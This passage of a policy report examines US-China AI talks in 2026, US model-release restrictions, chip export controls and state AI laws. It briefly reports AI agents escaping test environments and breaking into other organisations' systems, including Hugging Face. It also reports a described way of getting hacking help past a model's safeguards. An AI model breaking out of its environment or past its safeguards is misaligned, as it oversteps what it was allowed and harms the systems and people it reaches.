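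Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Washington sent technical experts to the meeting to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted the chip controls lifted. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led Beijing's delegation. In Geopolitechs' view, Beijing saw the meeting largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, and had earlier used climate talks the same way.

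*A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, describes the American officials from the National Security Council and the State Department as generalists without the technical capacity or authority to deal with frontier models. If that is right, better-matched delegations would not have been enough, because neither government had an agency that could carry out what the delegates agreed to.

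In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks for this statement. In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out that the statement was not a formal agreement and that neither side's policy depended on the other's. Each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in control, and they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

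In the terms of the earlier games, restraint was probably already each side's best choice, since few governments would want a machine to decide on nuclear war whatever their rival did. The statement is therefore weak evidence that the two countries would accept a limit that required them to give something up. It also doesn't prevent AI from shaping the warnings and options that reach the person who decides. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whose views AI Safety China summarises, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two governments to agree on more detailed red lines.

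### Beijing, May 2026

The Geneva channel ended when the American administration changed in January 2025, and official talks on AI stopped for about two years. MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival of talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic gave selected organisations, none of them Chinese, access so that they could repair their systems. Dario Amodei turned down a request from a Chinese think tank.

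Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. The US government issued no matching statement, but Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account in television interviews. Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails", but that it was "a little hard" to propose them while the countries were competing.

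Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about four months. By then he had publicly ruled out a pause. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, quotes his remarks of 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The paper offers two interpretations. China's refusal may be the real obstacle, in which case Chinese cooperation could change the American position. Or it may be a convenient reason for something Washington wants to do anyway, and cooperation would then have no effect.

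A credible Chinese offer to pause would matter in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Trump's remarks fit the prisoner's dilemma better. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A president who believes that would have reason to race even against a rival he fully trusted. Outsiders cannot be sure which view drives the administration's policy, because China has not publicly offered a pause that would test Bessent's claim.

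### Washington and Shenzhen, autumn 2026

Bessent met Chinese officials on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, which ran from 23 to 25 September. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. They had also suggested asking American and Chinese AI companies to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent cyberattacks. At the summit, the two governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, and each published its own text. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments' accounts of that meeting differ more than their September texts.

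| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington: dialogue | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026" | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026" |
| Washington: incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Washington: name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Continues to say "AI" |
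| Shenzhen: military AI | Humans must be involved in military decisions, and AI must not take major military action on its own | A general call to keep AI under human control, with no specific safety mechanism |

The September texts match in substance. Both refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that the two governments counted the pre-summit talks as the first round. But the Chinese text does not use the vocabulary that the White House said the two sides had agreed on. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, although most researchers use it for systems far more capable than people. The difference in vocabulary would matter if the two governments had to decide which systems a rule covered. It also shows that an American announcement of a joint agreement is not, by itself, good evidence of what Beijing thinks it has accepted.

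The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks so far, but the governments have announced very little about how it will work. The White House does not say what counts as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In mid-November the public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

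In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its environment during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under the American proposal, Washington would have had to decide whether this was a threat to national security before warning Beijing, and the published terms do not specify who would decide or how quickly. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, writes that if such an agent had attacked Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might have mistaken an accident for a deliberate attack and retaliated, which a warning could prevent. Xiao also mentions that an open Chinese model helped to contain the July incident.

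A warning channel can reduce that danger even if both countries go on racing, but it does much less to support a binding rule. Each government reports on itself and can stay silent when a report would be embarrassing or would reveal a new capability. A government that was breaking an agreement would be unlikely to report it, so the channel supplies little of the detection that Coe and Vaynman's model requires. The Center for American Progress, which also proposed an "AI red phone", acknowledges that the two countries have a mixed record of using such lines.

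Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he emphasised military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement.

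These are different commitments. A rule for every military decision would apply to a drone choosing its own target, while a rule for major operations might allow that as long as an officer had ordered the attack. Bessent did not define "involved" either, so the word could in some sense include a person who approves a machine's recommendations in a few seconds.

According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, published by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi asked both countries to prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the ministry does not describe any specific safety mechanism agreed by the leaders. Chinese summaries of summits are often short, so the omission does not prove that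 Bessent invented anything, though he may have treated a general remark by Xi as agreement to something more specific. Until Beijing confirms the terms, the understanding is weaker than the 2024 nuclear statement, which both leaders endorsed in the same words.

Even a signed version would be hard to verify. Satellites can be used to count missile silos, but not to tell whether a person or a program chose a target, and a military could switch from one to the other with a software update. Inspectors would need access to command systems, which both countries would be very reluctant to show each other.

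It is unclear whether officials held the November round of the dialogue. On 17 November, EconoTimes described it as still to come, and in his remarks after Shenzhen, as reported by Reuters, Bessent mentioned the leaders' agreement but no separate session. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expects them to discuss trade, in particular a set of tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce. The United States is hosting the summit and, Stan reports, has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

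### Who should make the rules

On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but he accepted that AI's harmful side needed careful management. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's appeal for cooperation. Officials in each government had already taken their leader's position. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi called in October for joint discussion of "globally applicable rules and standards".

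In his published remarks at the two summits, Xi named no limit that China would accept on its own models and did not mention inspections, so the remarks do not establish that China wants binding rules and the United States is blocking them. He told Trump in September that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). This is also an argument against chip controls. Daley's work on verification suggests that the country that is behind has more to gain from coordination than the leader does, so until somebody proposes terms, Xi gives up little by supporting it.

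The two governments also disagree about the forum. Washington accepts talks between two countries but rejects global rules. Beijing has long wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, another of the scholars in AI Safety China's survey, says that governance cannot become a closed club of a few technological powers. A treaty between the United States and China would require Washington to accept rules and Beijing to accept, at least at first, an agreement with very few members.

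### Experts without authority, and chips on the table

Mismatched delegations could easily recur, because in both countries the people who understand frontier models lack the authority to make decisions about them. Asia Society's Center for China Analysis calls this the "expertise-authority gap". In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has more experience testing frontier models than any other government body, but it cannot block a release. It is also politically exposed. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In Beijing, several ministries share responsibility, and none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

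Bessent leads for the United States because the AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations that he already ran. He is close to the president, which gives the dialogue political weight that the Geneva talks lacked. But the Treasury has little experience with AI, and his role means that the same people negotiate over tariffs, chips and AI safety. If the tariff truce broke down, the AI dialogue could end too.

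Many American analysts want to keep chips out of the safety talks. Singer rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease its export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. MacCarthy and Schonander agree, and they also oppose using safety talks to hold back Chinese capabilities. Such a deal warrants caution because a safety promise may be hard to check, and the deal would give China access to the chips it would need to break a limit on training.

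Excluding chips, however, makes a deal harder to sustain. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal holds only if the monitoring side can offer a large enough reward for compliance, and access to chips is the most obvious thing China wants that Washington can give or take back. Without it, the main reward for Chinese restraint is American restraint, which Bessent has ruled out. The United States could release chips in stages, only as inspectors confirmed compliance. This might work better than a single bargain, but it would need a verification system that does not yet exist.

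Xiao asks, more modestly, that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks. The US Commerce Department did the opposite in November. On the Monday before Trump met Xi, it moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The summit still went ahead, which supports the view of Chris McGuire, a former Biden official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, that tighter controls need not prevent cooperation on safety. But this is only one summit, and it is hard to know what Beijing might have offered without the new restrictions.

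### China's two conditions

Shortly before the September talks, a post by the state broadcaster China Central Television set out two principles for discussing AI with the United States. Observers widely took them as Beijing's conditions. The Center for American Progress gives them in translation.

One proposal was that the two sides distinguish a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and the Center wants negotiations to start there. The distinction would be difficult to apply because the same ability can belong to both categories. A model that finds flaws in software is a commercial product, a tool for defence and a potential weapon. The governments also have incentives to draw the line differently. Washington presents chip controls as security policy, while Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold back a competitor. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has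 noted that even "loss of control", the danger that people will no longer be able to correct or stop an AI system, has several definitions in Chinese debate.

The other condition was that Washington first prove that any rules "are equally effective against its own companies". The post singled out Anthropic and asked why the United States should seek limits on Chinese releases before investigating its own developers and subjecting them to outside audits. The Center thinks the United States has mostly met this condition. The federal government has restricted releases of American models but not Chinese open-weight models, state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028.

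The audits and the federal review do not yet meet the condition, which requires proof. The audits have not started, and the review is secret, so Chinese officials cannot confirm that it constrains anyone. Washington could easily provide some proof by publishing the review framework, as the Center and members of Congress have demanded.

Both conditions reflect a fear of being drawn into an unequal deal. Cai says that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessments and compliance systems that the United States alone had designed. She also warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models or scientific exchange. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators were harsher, saying that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the race and would tighten its controls whatever happened. American officials are also suspicious. Bessent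 said after Shenzhen that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

### What the talks should aim for

MacCarthy and Schonander want government specialists to meet regularly, without negotiating, to compare how they test for three dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Each country would then decide for its own reasons whether to act, an approach based on Matt Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action. They explicitly reject a binding treaty as the goal. Limits on releases might come up eventually, but only after a long period of building confidence.

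Singer's proposal is similar but concentrates on testing, which he compares to crash tests for cars. He suggests that the two sides exchange methods for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They would withhold the prompts that extract sensitive data and any specialist biological knowledge. He thinks the chances are better than in 2024 because Chinese institutions now study the same dangers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results resembled his company's.

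These plans are realistic, and the September agreement looks closer to them than to anything bolder. Their weakness is that parallel action rules out the reciprocity that sustains restraint in the repeated games. If neither country may make its conduct conditional on the other's, each will take only the precautions it would have taken anyway. Exchanges about testing could still help indirectly. If similar tests showed both governments that a country endangers itself by racing even when the other holds back, they would be playing the assurance game rather than the prisoner's dilemma. They would also have some of the shared measurements that any later rule would need.

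The Center for American Progress thinks this is too slow, because recursive self-improvement may be near. Before the September talks, it proposed that the two governments discuss pacing directly. It asked for an emergency line, an agreed definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing, a commitment to share research on alignment and control, and a joint statement by the presidents. The governments set up the emergency line and promised further talks, but the published terms don't mention pacing.

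The Center's case rests on self-interest more than trust. An AI system that spread chaos across China would threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and the Center thinks the party probably worries more about an American company rushing out an uncontrollable model than about China's own developers. This gives China a good reason to want American restraint but a weaker reason to accept restraint itself, since Chinese leaders who thought their own companies were under control might see no need for a reciprocal limit.

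Chinese scholars tend to fall between these positions. Like the Brookings authors, they want a narrow agenda, and Xiao has called a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic". But several of their proposals are reciprocal. Cai wants both sides to exchange incident reports and methods of evaluating models. Xiao suggests agreeing on categories of critical infrastructure to protect, along with voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber operations. She would start with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, a sensible step because it would make the new channel usable before the governments settle the harder questions about it. She also criticises Beijing for failing to publish a clear agenda, which has let the United States shape much of the discussion.

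Asia Society's Center for China Analysis expects even a layered set of technical channels and confidence-building measures to take at least one to two years. That could be too late for the most advanced systems if development keeps accelerating, but neither government has shown it is ready for a faster route.

The Center for American Progress's proposal on research depends less on agreement between the two countries. The Center argues that better alignment and control techniques give no country a lasting advantage, and that keeping them secret makes it more likely that someone else will build an uncontrollable system. The United States could therefore gain from publishing them even if China published nothing, particularly if Chinese developers used the work in open-weight models. Publication might also help a later agreement, because faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain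 in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

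## US federal policy: acceleration, chip export controls and restricted model releases

The US administration took office promising to free AI developers from restrictions. It changed course because it came to see some models as security risks, mainly for their usefulness in cyberattacks. By the time Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States could not pause, the administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models and persuaded OpenAI to delay the general release of one of its models. Its strongest measures relied on export control laws.

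### The reversal of 2025

In October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order directing the federal government to ensure the safety of AI systems and promote American leadership in the technology, according to the summary in AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order required AI companies to run safety tests and share the results. Donald Trump repealed it within days of returning to office in January 2025 and told agencies to remove regulatory obstacles, according to Gao (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In July his administration released the AI Action Plan, which described AI as a race to be won, and in December he signed another order targeting state AI laws.

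The administration argued that regulation would slow American companies and make the country lose its lead. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced late in the Biden administration. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world and controlled some model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) contrasts that statement with the department's actions a year later.

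These changes removed general rules for AI developers but left the export control statutes in place, so the government could still restrict a particular company or product on security grounds without new legislation.

### The June order

Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that Claude Mythos could find unknown software flaws made the security problem hard to ignore. Officials first considered a mandatory 90-day review, according to The Next Web, but settled on a voluntary 30-day one. The result was Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its text is dated 2 June, although some accounts put it a day earlier.

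The order gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks and a voluntary framework for developers. The process would set a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency may designate a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order states that these provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

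By its terms, the order created a voluntary arrangement that a developer could decline without penalty. The arrangement was also narrow because its threshold depends on cyber capabilities. A model would not be covered merely because it could help someone make a biological weapon or because its developer could not reliably control it.

### The withdrawal of Mythos and Fable

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The requirement applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

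The letter gave no details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws found this way were minor, that other public models could find them too, and that no tester had yet found a universal way to bypass the safeguards. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

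Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and the government never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge who was right about the danger. The complaint about procedure is easier to assess. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. It had proposed such a system on 10 June, two days before the letter arrived.

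The legal basis combined established practice with new claims. Commerce can tell a company by private letter that a particular export needs a licence, and it has often used these "is-informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to named customers in China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that, for the Anthropic letter, the department cited a statutory power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

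The law firm Mayer Brown found several steps in Commerce's argument novel. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote use of software generally was not. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think the department lacks it now. Commerce had turned a rule about the intelligence services of a few countries into a worldwide restriction on every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued to strike down the directive, arguing in part that it went beyond the statute.

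Commerce relaxed the restriction in stages. On 26 June it let selected organisations that defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, and on 1 July Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. It is hard to tell from his statement whether the model had become safer or officials had become less worried.

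It is also unclear why Commerce singled out Anthropic. The Pentagon had named the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security notes that some observers suspected the government of targeting it. The reported bypass is a less political explanation. The government's treatment of OpenAI later that month also weakens the theory that it was concerned only with Anthropic.

### The controlled release of GPT-5.6

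On 25 June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies got access the next day. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the company said such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and defenders.

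The limits ended in early July. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported this, a White House official disputed that the government had given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company had never needed permission.

That is legally correct, because the government had not issued OpenAI an order. But OpenAI received the request thirteen days after Anthropic had lost its two best models because of a single letter. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology quoted by Gao, calls the arrangement a "soft compliance system," in which a developer has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree, including goodwill in Washington, so its compliance does not prove that it felt threatened. But a company in its position would still have had to consider the possible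 consequences of refusing.

### An unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework at the White House with more than a dozen companies, but decided not to publish it.

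Most of what is known about the framework comes from people who attended or were briefed. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though one source said officials had clearly defined neither condition. No single agency is in charge of the framework. Developers submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, during which it stays in a secure environment and the company's own staff may have only limited access to it. The limit on staff access could be valuable, since most proposals for regulating releases ignore what companies do with a model before release.

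Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be exempt, including the leading Chinese ones. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration considered acting against Chinese open-weight models after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, but held off when American technology companies objected. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued that open models increase competition and help defenders.

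The exemption also has a practical reason. Export controls apply to technology leaving the United States, but a Chinese developer publishes its model from abroad, so Washington cannot make it wait 30 days. To restrict such a model, the government would have to stop Americans from downloading or hosting it, which would be hard to enforce and would not affect users elsewhere. The strictest American review therefore falls on American companies, while their Chinese competitors can release similar models at any time. In the games described earlier, this corresponds to restraint by one side alone, which is easier to sustain for 30 days than for a year.

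Critics with very different politics describe all this as licensing. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls it a "secret, de facto licensing system", and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute calls it a "de facto licensing regime". Thierer told Nolan that it was becoming more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration had done. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Fortune (2026) that the decision not to publish was "baffling", and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

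The description was literally accurate for Anthropic in June, because the letter required a licence, but for OpenAI it was true only in effect. Nobody outside the process can say whether it fits the framework, because the public cannot see what happens to a developer that refuses to take part or whose model does badly in the review. The legal advocacy group Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to find out. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the government built the process without any legislation or legal authority. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reports that a week after the lawsuit, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework.

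### Chip controls, a product of the race

The firmest federal rules on AI apply to hardware. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration barred American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their most advanced AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) describes. Later rules widened the controls and closed gaps. The controls are binding because a company that exports a controlled chip without a licence breaks federal law.

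Competition with China made the chip export controls possible. They cost American chip companies sales, but China loses the computing power, so a government that wants to win the race has good reason to impose them. The controls therefore show that Washington can regulate a powerful industry over its objections, but they are poor evidence that it would accept limits on the American side.

Even so, the government has loosened some controls. Until January 2026, it refused licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China by default. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. Exporters must show that the sales will not make American customers wait longer for chips, and an independent American laboratory must test samples. Buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Shipments of a chip to China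 and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

None of these conditions required China to do anything about AI safety. Washington traded some chip access for commercial and security assurances from companies, so it now has less to offer if it ever wants a "chips for safety" deal.

On 16 November, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Commerce issued a rule that tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been able to avoid the limits on shipments by renting American chips in other countries' data centres, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls a "path of least resistance". The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under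 a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' computing power, added up across a data centre or a group of linked ones. The January rule covers chips rated below 21,000, so about 570 chips near that ceiling would reach the threshold. A frontier training run needs far more, so the rule should also catch a good deal of ordinary commercial work, although it exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social networks use.

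The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that Commerce may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them. The Bureau of Industry and Security normally writes its own rules, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one. Bessent's department therefore drafted new chip controls while he led the talks with China.

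According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. Commerce removed the published rule that came closest to covering frontier models five months after restricting two of them by private letter.

### Do the controls slow China down?

Chinese developers have found ways around each version of the controls. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a history covering 2022 to 2024, explains that the first rules relied too heavily on how fast chips exchange data, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after sale. The rules also made too little allowance for how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made processor well beyond the manufacturing level the controls were meant to permit. More recently, US officials have suspected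 Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips.

These cases show that the controls leak, but not that they have no effect. CSIS describes the use of many weaker chips as "radically inefficient", and an inefficient method takes more money, electricity and time. The Chinese government's repeated demands for an end to the controls also suggest that they hurt. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without them. Nolan describes the open-weight releases of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot as uncomfortably close to the American frontier. On that evidence, the controls may have made China's progress more expensive, but they have not given the United States a long enough lead to be comfortable slowing down.

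A longer lead would improve safety only if the leader used it for that purpose. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 allow the leader a safety level of 0.4 (0.2 divided by 0.5). If chip controls lengthened the lead to 0.3, the leader could raise safety to 0.6, but if they also raised enmity to 0.75, the level would fall back to 0.4. Whether the real controls have done more to lengthen the lead or to raise enmity is a matter of judgement, and the AI Action Plan gives little reason to think Washington would use a longer lead to be more cautious.

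The controls might be more useful for verification. To enforce them, American officials need to know where advanced chips are, who rents them and in what quantities. Inspectors would need much the same information to police a limit on large training runs. At present only Washington receives it, and China has strong reasons to resist supplying it. But if both governments ever wanted an agreement based on compute, negotiators could build on the system for tracking chips.

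### Quick to impose and quick to lift

In June 2026, an accelerationist US administration took two leading American models off the market within hours, without waiting for China to do the same. This counts against the strongest version of the argument, made by some sceptics of binding rules, that a government racing for the lead will never restrain its own developers.

The government could act so fast because export law puts few procedural limits on it. According to the Federal Register notice for the January chip rule, the statute exempts such actions from the usual requirements to consult the public and delay the start date. But the government can lift restrictions as easily as it imposes them. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, the limits on GPT-5.6 lasted about two weeks, and chip policy loosened and tightened within a year.

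The government's response also seems to depend on the kind of danger. It issued a binding order over a reported way of getting hacking help from Fable. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, which is closer to loss of control. The government is not known to have issued a comparable order in response, and the framework it completed on 1 August was still voluntary. Officials may find it easier to act on a threat that resembles espionage than on one that comes from the model itself.

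Secrecy also weakens whatever deterrence these measures provide. In the first game described earlier, restraint was a developer's best choice whatever its rival did once the expected penalty for racing exceeded 4. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all careless developers receive a penalty of 10. Their expected penalty is 5, which is enough to make restraint the best choice. But if developers cannot find out what the government wants, careful ones may be penalized too. If three in ten of them are, taking care lowers a developer's expected penalty by only 2, and restraint is then the better choice only if the developer is certain that its rival will also hold back. Anthropic said it had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others, and it still received the letter.

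The government has a reason to classify its cyber tests. If it published them, developers could train their models to pass them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses to look for. Those risks do not explain why companies outside the process cannot read the deadlines, the criteria for choosing trusted partners or the consequences of refusing.

The restrictions' reversibility causes a separate problem abroad. Even if Washington published the framework to meet China's demand for proof, Beijing would still have to consider that a single official could lift the restrictions whenever they became inconvenient. A statute would be harder to undo. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes how both leading developers had asked for one by mid-June. OpenAI proposed a mandatory evaluation before release by an agency that could not block the model, while Anthropic wanted the government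 to be able to block or reverse the release of models that failed evaluation. Either proposal would need Congress to act, and in the meantime several states had passed their own laws.

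## State AI laws in the United States and the contest over a federal law

California, home to most of the leading American developers, came close to enacting a strict statute in August 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations) of compute. Developers would have needed a way to shut such a model down completely and an outside audit every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. If a violation hurt people or put the public in imminent danger, the state could have sought penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model just above the cost threshold, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

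OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and that such rules should come from the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a risky setting. Yet a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold, so he probably objected less to the threshold than to the duties and penalties attached to it in the earlier bill.

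When state senator Scott Wiener followed SB 1047 with SB 53, he dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the penalties that grew with the cost of training. He kept the published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills in California, New York and Michigan had shifted from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

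### Three similar laws

New York followed with the RAISE Act in December 2025 and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026. All three states place the heaviest duties on large frontier developers.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP with annual revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Large frontier developers |
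| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers | Register with the state, publish a safety framework | Publish a safety framework, submit to audits |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |

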